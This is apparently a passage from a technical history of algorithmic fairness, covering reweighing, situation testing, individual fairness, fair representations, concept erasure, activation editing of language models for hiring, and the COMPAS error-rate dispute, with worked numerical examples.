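P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

The numerator is the share of people who would be in this group and have this label if group and label were independent, and the denominator is the observed share.

| | People | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
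| Women hired | 2 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women rejected | 3 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Men hired | 4 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men rejected | 1 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |

After weighting, the hiring rate is three in five in both groups. A model trained on the weighted data can still predict hiring at different rates for the two groups, because the weights balance the labels but do not change the features.

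For models that cannot use weights, the same arithmetic gives the number of records to duplicate or drop. A version called preferential sampling duplicates and drops borderline records first. Kamiran and Calders tested it on Census Income, which has 48,842 records from the US census and a label for whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. The gap between men and women in a decision tree's predictions fell from 16.48 percentage points to 3.32, while its accuracy on unaltered records fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. Predicting a low income for everybody would be right 76.3% of the time and leave no gap, so the tree lost 1.75 points of its original 9.75-point advantage over that baseline.

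They also worked out the least accuracy a perfect predictor would lose by closing the gap in approval rates. If the lender in the first section could foresee every repayment, it would approve 600 people in group 0 and 400 in group 1. To approve 500 in each, it has to refuse 100 people who would repay and lend to 100 who would not, which makes 200 errors in 2,000 decisions. No other method of closing the gap makes fewer errors if the total number of loans stays the same.

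Calders and Verwer's *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (2010) changed the model instead of the data. Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that treats the features as independent of one another once the label is known. One of the three approaches adds a hidden variable for the label each person would have had without discrimination, and estimates it from the records. This requires an assumption about how the discrimination worked. Choosing borderline cases to relabel also relies on such an assumption, but less explicitly.

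### Explainable and unexplained gaps

All these methods try to remove the whole gap between groups. In Census Income, women worked an average of 36.4 hours a week and men 42.4. A model that predicts equal average incomes for men and women will predict lower pay for a man than for a woman who works the same hours. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011), called this reverse discrimination and proposed removing only the part of the gap that a legitimate attribute, such as working hours, does not explain.

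They began with a model of a prejudiced decision-maker who scores each applicant fairly on qualifications, adds a fixed bonus b for men or subtracts b for women, and accepts everyone above a threshold. The bias changes the result only for applicants near the threshold, which is a reason to relabel them first. The model is also a claim about what causes the decision, much like the equations of a structural causal model.

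In their example, a university has two programmes and 1,000 applicants of each sex.

| | Medicine, women | Medicine, men | Computer science, women | Computer science, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Admitted | 120 (15%) | 50 (25%) | 70 (35%) | 360 (45%) |
| Admitted at the corrected rate | 160 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 80 (40%) | 320 (40%) |

The university admits 41% of men and 19% of women, a gap of 22 points. To find out how much of this comes from the choice of programme, Žliobaitė and colleagues gave both sexes the same admission rate within each programme, halfway between the actual rates for men and women. At those rates the university would admit 36% of men and 24% of women. So 12 points are explainable, because more women apply to the more selective programme, and the other 10 are what they called bad discrimination. In general, for an explanatory attribute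 E with values e,

explainable gap = Σₑ [P(e | men) − P(e | women)] × P*(accepted | e)

where P* is the corrected rate.

The answer depends on how the analyst chooses P*. Using each programme's overall admission rate, which is 17% in medicine and 43% in computer science, would raise the explainable part to 15.6 points and reduce the bad part to 6.4. But medicine's overall rate is low partly because the university discriminates against women and most applicants to medicine are women, so this choice would count some of the discrimination as selectivity. The halfway rate avoids this if the bias helps men as much as it hurts women, as the model assumes.

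Žliobaitė and colleagues then relabelled or resampled the data separately within each value of E. On the Census Income dataset, this brought the unexplained gap close to zero for nearly every choice of E and reduced accuracy by at most five points. The earlier methods overcorrected, leaving men at a disadvantage, when E was marital status and, to a lesser extent, when it was age or working hours.

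Statistics cannot determine which attributes may serve as explanations. The relationship attribute explains much of the income gap between the sexes, but only because the values "husband" and "wife" reveal sex. Žliobaitė and colleagues left the choice to the law or to experts. Later causal definitions also require someone to make this choice, by designating resolving variables. The method also takes the explanatory attribute as given, so if employers offer women fewer hours, or a university keeps its medical program small because mostly women apply, the resulting gap still counts as explainable.

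### Situation testing with nearest neighbours

A gap between groups, whether or not other factors explain it, doesn't show which people a decision-maker treated unfairly. Investigators of housing and job discrimination have long used situation testing to examine individual cases. They send out pairs of applicants who differ only in, say, race, and compare the responses. In 2011 Binh Thanh Luong, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini adapted situation testing to records of past decisions.

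Their method finds the k people most similar to a given person in that person's own group and the k most similar in the other group. Suppose a bank refused a woman a loan, and k is 10. If the bank also refused seven of the ten women most like her but two of the ten men most like her, the difference in refusal rates is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The method counts her as discriminated against if the difference reaches a threshold the analyst sets. To clean the data for training, the analyst changes her label to an approval.

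Luong and colleagues kept relabelling the data until similar people had consistent labels, whereas Kamiran and Calders changed as few labels as they could. Kamiran and Calders thought the data relabelled by Luong and colleagues was probably more satisfactory legally than their own, but that it was unclear whether a model trained on it would be free of discrimination.

The ten similar men are used to estimate what the bank would have done had this applicant been a man, which nobody can observe. The estimate is good only if the records contain everything the bank considered and the similarity measure uses the right features. In the redlining example, if neighbourhood counts towards similarity, a Black applicant's closest matches of both races will mostly come from the same area. The bank gives nearly all of them bad ratings, so the difference between the races will be close to zero and the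 method will find no discrimination. If neighbourhood does not count, the method may find redlining, but it may also treat a bank's legitimate concern about local property prices as discrimination.

### Labels that are not decisions

The assumption that unfairness lies in past decisions fits hiring records well, but not the datasets these researchers used to test their methods. The German credit data come from loans that a bank had granted, and the label "bad" means that the borrower did not keep to the contract. The label in Census Income is a person's income, which no single official decided. If an analyst relabels a woman with a low income as a high earner, the new record is false, even if her low pay was unjust.

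Kamiran and Calders noted that correct labels could also lead to discrimination. They described a bank that cannot observe whether an applicant's family would help with the mortgage after a job loss. If family support varies with ethnicity, the bank can predict defaults better by using ethnicity, but doing so is still illegal. They also cited car insurance, where men have more accidents, but the European Court of Justice ruled in March 2011 that, from December 2012, insurers could no longer charge women less.

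The same weights remove the gap whether the labels record real loan defaults or prejudiced hiring decisions, but a loss of accuracy means something different in each case. With real defaults, a less accurate model leads the lender to make more bad loans or refuse more good customers. With prejudiced hiring, a model can lose accuracy just by not reproducing the prejudice. Kamiran and Calders conceded that insisting on high accuracy was debatable in the second case, but they kept it as their measure because any other would have required them to assume which labels were wrong.

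## 2011 onward: measuring similarity and hiding group membership in the data

Situation testing compares similar people to find discrimination in records of past decisions. While Luong and colleagues were adapting it to databases, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, required that new decisions treat similar people similarly. One of their motivating examples was online advertising. A tracking network sorted website visitors into 66 market segments by their browsing history, shopping and location, and the bank Capital One used the segments to decide which credit card to show them. Months of online activity can easily act as a proxy for race or sex.

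### Similar people, similar chances

Their definition, individual fairness, requires that people who are similar for the task receive similar decisions. A decision rule M gives each person x a probability distribution over outcomes, written Mx. For a loan, this is just the person's chance of approval. The distance d(x, y) measures how different two people are for the purpose of this decision, from 0 for no relevant difference to 1 for the largest possible one. D measures the distance between two distributions. The rule is fair if, for every pair of people x and y,

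D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. For a yes-or-no decision, the simplest choice of D is the difference between the two applicants' chances of approval. If they are at distance 0.1 and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

An ordinary cut-off score usually breaks this condition. It gives the applicant just above the line a chance of approval of 1 and the applicant just below it a chance of 0, although the two are nearly identical. Dwork and colleagues therefore allowed random decisions, which let the chance of approval rise gradually.

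Giving everyone the same chance always satisfies the condition, but is useless to a lender. So the decision-maker also states a loss L(x, a) for giving outcome a to person x, and looks for the fair rule with the lowest expected loss:

minimise the average over all x of Σₐ μₓ(a) L(x, a)

subject to D(μₓ, μ_y) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair

where μₓ(a) is the probability that x receives outcome a. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

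Suppose a lender expects to gain 3 units by lending to applicant P, lose 1 by lending to Q and lose 4 by lending to R. Without a fairness constraint, it lends only to P and gains 3. Now suppose the distance is 0.2 between P and Q, 0.3 between Q and R, and 0.5 between P and R. The best fair rule approves P with probability 0.5, Q with probability 0.3 and R never, for an expected gain of 1.2. Raising P's chance further would require raising R's too, and the lender would lose more than it gained.

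### Why equal rates are not enough

Dwork and colleagues gave three examples of decisions that satisfy demographic parity and are still plainly unfair to individuals.

In the first case, the most talented students in one group go into engineering, and the most talented in the other go into finance. An organisation unaware of this selects people with a background in economics. It can take equal shares of both groups and still miss the most talented students in the first group.

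The second involves bad faith. Suppose the lender from the first section approves 500 people in each group, choosing them from the 600 who would repay in group 0 but from the 600 who would default in group 1. Approval rates are equal, and the lender can later use the 500 defaults to justify no longer lending to group 1. Dwork and colleagues called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They cited reports of a milder version, in which firms interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take less care to invite the best ones.

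The third concerns subgroups. An advertiser can show an advertisement to equal shares of both groups but choose members of one group who are likely to want the product and members of the other who are not. The people who click will then come mostly from the first group.

Individual fairness implies demographic parity when the groups are similar enough, as measured by the earthmover distance. If each group is pictured as a pile of earth spread over the possible kinds of people, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where moving a unit of earth from x to y takes d(x, y) units of work. For groups of equal size, it is the smallest possible average distance within pairs when each member of one group is paired with a member of the other.

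This holds because the gap in approval rates equals the average difference in chances of approval within the pairs, and individual fairness limits each difference to d(x, y). The gap therefore cannot exceed the average distance. For example, suppose group 0 has creditworthiness scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, group 1 has 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and d is the difference in score. Pairing the scores in order gives an average distance of 0.1, so no individually fair rule can have a gap above 10 percentage points. Setting each person's chance of approval equal to their score produces exactly that gap.

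If the similarity measure places two groups far apart, individual fairness permits large gaps in how they are treated. Dwork and colleagues imagined a minority whose members nearly all have low credit scores, in a population where most people have high ones. Requiring both parity and individual fairness would force a lender to treat almost everyone alike. Without parity, a lender hostile to the minority could show all low scorers an insulting advertisement, losing most of its minority customers and few others. Their compromise, which they called fair affirmative action, requires parity between the groups and individual fairness within each group. It relaxes individual fairness only for pairs of people from different groups, and keeps the average violation small.

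### Who decides what similar means

All of this depends on the metric d. As in situation testing, someone has to decide whether a feature such as neighbourhood counts towards similarity. The mathematics works equally well either way, so whoever chooses d decides what may count against a person.

Dwork and colleagues acknowledged that justifying the metric was among the hardest parts of their framework. They expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. They noted that lenders and colleges already use metrics of a sort, such as credit scores and combinations of grades and test results. But Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018) warned in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* that credit scores may encode past discrimination.

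One justification for affirmative action is that test scores understate the potential of people who went to worse schools. Dwork and colleagues showed how to build this into the metric by treating the strongest members of a disadvantaged group as similar to the strongest members of the other group, even when their scores differ. Someone who thinks the scores measure what matters will reject that metric, so two people can accept the same definition of individual fairness and still disagree about which decisions are fair.

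Having experts judge every pair is also impractical, because the lender's 2,000 applicants form 1,999,000 pairs. Kim and colleagues therefore asked for judgements on a random sample of pairs and enforced the condition only on average, within many overlapping sets of pairs. If the average distance in a set is 0.01 and the method allows an extra 0.01, the predictions for at least 80% of the pairs in the set differ by no more than 0.1. The number of judgements needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets. The method guarantees little about any particular pair, and nothing about groups of similar people that the chosen sets fail to pick out.

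### Learning a representation instead

In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) wanted to avoid specifying the metric by hand. The linear program covers only the people it was solved for, so they also wanted a method that works for new applicants. They proposed that a trusted party convert everyone's features into a fair representation, Z, which keeps useful information and hides group membership. Lenders, employers or advertisers would receive only Z and could then use any prediction method.

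Z is based on K prototypes, which are invented people v₁ to v_K with their own feature values. The method assigns each real person to the prototypes by probability, with closer prototypes more likely:

P(Z = k | x) = exp(−d(x, vₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(x, vⱼ))

With two prototypes at distances 1 and 2, for instance, the person belongs to the nearer one with probability 0.73. Here d is a weighted sum of squared differences between features, and the method learns the weights. It chooses the prototypes and weights to minimise a loss with three parts:

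L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y

- L_z adds up, over the prototypes, the difference between the two groups' average probabilities of belonging to each. It is zero when both groups use every prototype equally.
- L_x is the squared error in reconstructing a person's features from the prototypes, so it penalises lost information.
- L_y is the error in predicting the outcome from the prototypes.

The constants A_z, A_x and A_y set the balance between these aims.

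Zemel and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, each with a different protected attribute: the German credit data (age), the Adult census income data (sex), and hospital admissions for 147,473 patients from the Heritage Health Prize (being over 65). They compared it with ordinary logistic regression, Kamiran and Calders's relabelling, and logistic regression with a penalty for prejudice. Their method produced very small gaps between groups in the rate of positive predictions on all three datasets while keeping fairly high accuracy. On the Adult data, the largest difference between men and women in the use of any prototype was 0.0027.

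They also tested whether the representation would work for a new task. They trained a representation on the Adult data to predict income, then used it to predict age. Accuracy was less than 7% lower than with the original features, and the gap between men and women was more than 97% smaller.

To check individual fairness, they compared each person's prediction with those of that person's nearest neighbours, and their method gave the most consistent results. This check assumes that closeness in the recorded features is the right kind of similarity. The learned weights don't establish that it is, because the method picks them to reproduce features and predict labels. If the labels reflect prejudice, the learned metric will partly reflect it too.

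### What hiding the group guarantees

The appeal of a fair representation is that it limits what anyone can do with it, including a lender who wants to discriminate. The limit depends on the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of Z. Write p₀(z) and p₁(z) for the share of each group with representation z. The total variation distance is

TV = ½ Σ_z |p₀(z) − p₁(z)|

No classifier that uses only Z can have a gap in approval rates larger than TV. To prove it, let g(z) be the probability that the classifier approves someone with representation z. The difference in approval rates is

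Σ_z g(z) [p₀(z) − p₁(z)]

Because g(z) is between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when the classifier approves everyone whose z is more common in group 0 and nobody else. The sum then equals the total of the positive differences. Both distributions add up to 1, so the positive and negative differences cancel, and the positive ones total ½Σ|p₀ − p₁|, which is TV. Swapping the groups gives the same limit in the other direction. For continuous representations, an integral replaces the sum.

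Here is a small case with three possible representations.

| | Share of group 0 | Share of group 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| z₂ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| z₃ | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

TV is ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2, so if a lender uses only this representation, its acceptance rates for the two groups can differ by at most 20 percentage points. A lender that approves only z₁ reaches this limit, accepting 50% of group 0 and 30% of group 1. One that approves z₁ and z₃ accepts 70% of each group.

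The same number determines how well anyone can guess a person's group from Z. The best possible guesser is right (1 + TV)/2 of the time, averaged over the two groups, which is 60% here. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) uses this connection to calculate a limit on the gap in decisions from the lowest achievable error in predicting group.

A limit of zero is easy to reach, but the result may be useless. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) notes that assigning representations at random satisfies parity perfectly but gives the user no information. Kamiran and Calders had already calculated how many errors an otherwise perfect predictor must make to equalize approval rates. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved that for any classifier with equal approval rates, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference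 in their base rates. This is because a group's approval rate can differ from its base rate only through wrong decisions. For the lender in the first section, the minimum sum is 0.2.

Approving the same share of each group can make all the errors fall on one group. Suppose 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 would repay a loan. A lender that predicts repayment perfectly but approves 60% of each group makes no mistakes in group 0, while 20% of group 1 receive loans they will default on. If group 1 is 5% of applicants, the overall error rate is 1%, so an accuracy figure for the whole population would hide the problem.

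### Repairing features one at a time

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, started from the four-fifths rule. If a selection process breaks the rule, its decisions reveal something about who belongs to which group. Let β be the selection rate of the disadvantaged group, so the other group's rate is at least 1.25β. Guess that everyone selected belongs to the advantaged group and everyone rejected to the other. The average of the two groups' error rates is then at most

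(β + 1 − 1.25β) / 2 = ½ − β/8

So if no method can predict group membership from the features with an error this low, no decision based on those features can break the rule at that selection rate. For the lender in the first section, β is 0.44 and the threshold is 0.445. Guessing applicants' group from the lender's approvals gives an error of 0.44, just under the threshold, which is consistent with its ratio of 0.79, which breaks the rule. When few people are selected, the threshold is so close to 0.5, the error of blind guessing, that the test is very hard to pass.

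To repair a dataset, Feldman and colleagues change each numerical feature so that it has the same distribution in both groups, while keeping everyone's rank within their own group:

repaired value = F_M⁻¹(F_a(x))

F_a(x) is the share of group a with a value of x or less, and F_M⁻¹ turns that rank into a value on a common scale. With two groups, this value is halfway between the two groups' values at that rank. In an invented example, women's SAT scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, and the repair gives both of them 625. A partial repair moves each score a fraction λ of the way toward its fully repaired value. At λ = 0.5, her score becomes 687.5 and his becomes 562.5.

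Repair reduced usefulness much more on some datasets than on others. Feldman and colleagues measured usefulness as one minus the average of the error rates for positive and negative outcomes, so 50% is no better than chance. Full repair lowered it from about 74% to 72% on the Adult data and from about 72% to 50% on the German data.

The repair treats people who hold the same rank within their own groups as equal in merit. This makes sense if the groups' scores differ because of a biased test or unequal schooling, but much less sense if the scores measure a real difference in preparation. Race-norming used the same within-group ranking, and Feldman and colleagues remarked that their approach resembled selection practices that had come under legal scrutiny.

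Repairing each feature separately can also leave combinations of features that reveal group membership. Suppose two yes-or-no features are each split evenly in both groups, but always agree in group 0 and always disagree in group 1. Neither feature needs repair on its own, yet a lender that approves people whose two features match will accept everyone in group 0 and nobody in group 1.

### Fair autoencoders and adversaries

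Neural networks can transform all the features together. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, an encoder that compresses a person's features into a short list of numbers Z and a decoder that reconstructs the features from Z. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, also gave the decoder the protected attribute, so that Z would not need to carry it. In its basic form, their method maximises

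average log p(x | z, a) − KL(q(z | x, a) ‖ p(z)) − β × MMD(Z₀, Z₁)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps each person's encoding, q, close to a standard bell curve p(z) that is the same for both groups. The third, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares the groups' averages of many different functions of Z. With a suitable choice of functions, it is zero only if Z has the same distribution in both groups. A fuller version also predicts the label, because a representation trained without the label may discard information needed to predict it. In the model, group and Z are independent sources of the features. Researchers working on causal models later criticised this assumption because it need not describe how group membership affects people.

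The third term fixes a weakness in the prototype method, which matches only averages. Suppose half of group 0 belongs to the first of two prototypes with probability 1 and the other half with probability 0, while everyone in group 1 belongs to it with probability 0.5. The averages agree, so L_z is zero. But a lender that sees the probabilities and requires at least 0.6 will approve half of group 0 and nobody in group 1. On the Adult data, Louizos and colleagues found that the prototype method had the best accuracy and the smallest gap in decisions. However, a random forest, which is a flexible non-linear classifier, could still find information about group membership in the method's representations.

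Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, replaced the fixed comparison with an opponent. A second network, the adversary, tries to predict group from Z while the encoder tries to make it fail:

min over the encoder, max over the adversary: α × reconstruction error + γ × prediction error − β × adversary's error

Training alternates between the encoder and the adversary. If the adversary is too weak, the encoder learns nothing useful from beating it, and if the adversary is too strong, the encoder gets too little guidance on how to improve. In a talk also called *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2023) recalled that their first formulation also set an encoder against a predictor of group, but training it was unstable, so they turned to prototypes.

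Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, chose an adversary's objective whose highest possible value is exactly the total variation distance. If even the best possible adversary cannot recover group membership from Z, the guarantee from the previous section covers every later user of Z, including those who only want accurate predictions and those who set out to discriminate. By also giving the adversary the true outcome Y, they could hide group membership separately among people with positive and negative outcomes, which gives equalized odds instead of demographic parity.

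In practice nobody trains against the best possible adversary. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* explains why this matters using mutual information, a measure of how much Z reveals about A. A particular adversary's success gives only a lower bound on the mutual information, so an encoder can push the bound down while the true value stays high. If the representation is then tested with another weak classifier, it can appear fair when it isn't. Its method instead minimises an upper bound, which limits the gap in decisions between groups whatever classifier is used later. For groups of equal size, a standard inequality gives gap ≤ √(2I), where I is the mutual information in natural units, so a value of 0.005 keeps the gap to at most 10 percentage points.

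### Information that came back

Researchers found the same problem in language data. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words used in similar ways have similar vectors. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found a direction that separates words such as "she" and "he". They removed it from words that ought to be neutral, such as names of occupations, by subtracting each vector's component along that direction:

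v′ = v − (v · g) g

where g is the gender direction, scaled to length 1. After this, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he".

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 2,500 words most strongly associated with each gender in the original embedding. They trained a non-linear classifier on 1,000 of these 5,000 words and tested it on the rest. It identified the original association of 98% of the test words before the correction and 89% after. The correction had removed one direction, but stereotypically female words were still close to one another, as were stereotypically male words.

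Adversarial training failed in a similar way. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained encoders on tweets until the adversary did no better than chance at predicting attributes such as the writer's race. A new classifier trained on the finished representations did substantially better than chance on the same data.

Some researchers responded by aiming for a weaker guarantee that could be proved, namely that linear classifiers cannot predict the attribute. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removed the direction it used, and repeated this until linear classifiers failed. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a formula that achieves this in one step and changes the vectors as little as possible on average. With two groups, the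 formula rescales the data so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, removes the component along the line between the groups' averages, and undoes the rescaling.

This works because linear classifiers can use only a difference between the groups' averages. A linear classifier gives each person the score w · z + b, and the usual loss functions are convex, so the average loss in a group is at least the loss at the group's average score. If both groups have the same average z, they also have the same average score. Giving everyone that score would therefore do at least as well as the classifier, so using z does not lower the loss.

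Non-linear classifiers can use differences between groups other than their averages. Suppose Z is a single number, equally likely to be −1 or 1 in group 0 and equally likely to be −2 or 2 in group 1. Both averages are zero, so linear erasure has nothing to remove, but a classifier that ignores the sign can tell the groups apart perfectly. A lender that uses even a simple cut-off, approving everyone above 1.5, accepts half of group 1 and nobody in group 0. Equal average scores do not guarantee equal approval rates, which is also the weakness of the prototype method.

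Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, compared methods for hiding group membership on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, and found that most well-known methods fail to remove it accurately. They suspect that this failure produced some of the benefits reported in earlier work, because removing the information can do harm. In one comparison on Dutch census data, a method that does remove it reduced the gap in positive predictions from 0.30 to 0.01 but raised the gap in error rates from 0.05 to 0.31. This is the conflict between equal approval rates and equal error rates described in the first section. The chance that the model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one also fell, from 0.90 to 0.71.

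### Editing language models

A language model also computes vectors, called activations, at every layer as it processes text. Researchers can change these while the model is running, without retraining it. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied this to hiring. They gave models résumés that differed in signs of race and sex, and asked which candidates to interview. Instructions not to discriminate had worked in simple tests but failed once the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over white candidates and women over men.

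Karvonen and Marks found directions in the activations that correlate with race and sex, and set the component along each direction to a neutral value instead of deleting it. This brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every case, and usually below 1 point, with little loss of general ability. Although they found the directions with a simple artificial dataset, the edit also worked in situations it was not built for.

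Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with two smaller models. One of them, Gemma 2B, admitted 26% more white than Black applicants to a hypothetical university. Averaging out the part of its activations that encoded race reduced the bias by 37% to 57%. But changing the prompt's format could change how the model represented race. Nguyen and Tan also found only limited evidence that an edit built for one task would work on another.

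These tests have an advantage over the earlier ones because a researcher can change only the name on a résumé and run the model again, which is impossible with past loan decisions. A small gap between the results shows that the edited model responds less to names and similar signals. The test cannot show whether the model still undervalues, for example, career breaks that are more common among women, because both versions of the résumé contain the same break.

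### Group information with different histories

Feature repair, fair autoencoders, adversaries and concept erasure all assume that unfairness comes from information about group membership in the features. That assumption is reasonable for redlining, but Parikh and colleagues argue that a representation that reveals someone's group is not in itself evidence of unfairness. A model that uses only symptoms will reveal a patient's sex if the disease affects men and women differently. Hiding group membership only among patients with the same diagnosis doesn't fully solve this, because if one group's patients tend to be more severely ill, the method has to give the same representation to patients who need different care.

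The methods are also observational, so they cannot separate harmful associations from harmless ones. For example, group 1 might have less work experience than group 0 in one town because employers refused for years to hire people from group 1, and in another because people from group 1 usually choose to stay longer at university. If the recorded numbers are the same in both towns, the prototypes' loss, the quantiles used for repair, the discrepancy between distributions and the adversary's error will also be the same, so each method will make the same changes in both.

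Individual fairness can treat the towns differently, since d does not have to come from the data. In the first town, a regulator could count four years of experience in group 1 as equal to six in group 0, and in the second it could compare the years directly. But the regulator has to know what happened in each town and decide how much it should matter. Zemel and colleagues saw a related limitation in their own method. They noted that an outcome such as success at university might really be more common in one group, and called for a framework that would impose neither equality nor quotas in such cases.

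## 2016: equal error rates and the dispute over criminal risk scores

Definitions of fairness based on error rates compare people who had the same outcome, so they do not require quotas or equal approval rates across groups. A lender may approve a larger share of one group if a larger share of that group repays its loans. These definitions became prominent in 2016, after journalists used error rates to argue that the criminal risk score COMPAS was biased against Black defendants and its developer replied with a different statistic.

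### ProPublica and Northpointe

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending. Its developer, Northpointe, labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014, counted medium and high scores as higher risk, and checked which defendants were arrested again within two years. It published its findings in May 2016 in *Machine Bias* and explained the method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

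| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Higher risk, among those with no new arrest | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Low risk, among those with a new arrest | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| New arrest, among those rated higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

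In this table, a positive prediction means higher risk and a positive outcome means a new arrest, so "positive" is bad for the person, unlike in the lending example.

ProPublica emphasised the errors in the third and fourth rows. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk label. Among those with a new arrest, white defendants were more likely than Black defendants to have a low-risk label. After adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests, ProPublica found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher-risk score.

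Northpointe relied on the last row. A judge who sees a higher-risk label can expect a new arrest about 60% of the time, whatever the defendant's race. Northpointe called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores differ.

The two kinds of statistic are easy to confuse. In its response to Northpointe, ProPublica wrote that 45% of higher-risk Black defendants were misclassified, compared with 23% of similar white defendants. But those figures are the shares of defendants with no new arrest who had been labeled higher-risk. Among defendants labeled higher-risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest.

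Northpointe's argument is easiest to see with a score that is exactly right. Suppose everyone has either a 10% or a 60% chance of a new arrest, the score reports it correctly, and the court labels everyone at 60% as higher risk. Group 0 has 800 people at 10% and 200 at 60%, while group 1 has 500 of each. In group 0, 720 people at 10% and 80 people at 60% will have no new arrest, so the false positive rate is 80/800, or 10%. In group 1, the corresponding numbers are 450 and 200, so the rate is 200/650, or 31%. The rates differ although the court gives the same label to everyone with the same risk. To equalise them using this score, the court would have to treat people with the same risk differently depending on their group.

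However, someone in group 1 who would not reoffend is three times as likely to get the higher-risk label. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calculated how this affects sentence length if the label determines the sentence. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average sentence between the groups is the difference between the long and short sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a higher-risk label meant twelve months in jail and a low-risk label meant none, Black defendants in Broward County with no new arrest would serve 5.4 months on average, and white defendants with no new arrest would serve 2.8.

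Chouldechova found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk label were about 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. When she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

### Four criteria

Equalized odds requires the true and false positive rates to be the same in every group:

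P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 1 and y = 0

Equal opportunity, which Cole had already proposed for tests in 1973, requires this only for y = 1. In lending, it means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. Predictive parity, Northpointe's criterion, swaps the prediction and the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1)

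Each side of this equation is a group's positive predictive value, or PPV. Calibration applies the same idea to every value of a score R instead of to a yes-or-no prediction:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 1), for every r

Some researchers also require these shares to equal r, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have a positive outcome.

A calibrated score can fail predictive parity. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose chance of repaying is either 60% or 90%. If half of the approved applicants in group 0 have a 90% chance, 75% of that group's approved applicants will repay. If only a fifth of those approved in group 1 have a 90% chance, 66% will repay. Chouldechova found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated and that it satisfied predictive parity when defendants scoring 5 or above were labeled higher-risk. It failed equalized odds across the range of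 possible cut-offs.

Calibration can also hide discrimination. If both groups repay at the same rate within each neighbourhood, a bank can produce a calibrated score by giving everyone their neighbourhood's average repayment rate. The bank can still use that score to refuse reliable borrowers in poor areas.

### Adjusting thresholds after training

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the names equalized odds and equal opportunity for two criteria it proposed as replacements for demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues objected that demographic parity lets a lender choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as Dwork and colleagues had shown. They added that this can happen without bad faith if the lender has little data about the second group. They also objected that demographic parity rules out perfect prediction when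 base rates differ. Kamiran and Calders had already calculated the resulting loss of accuracy.

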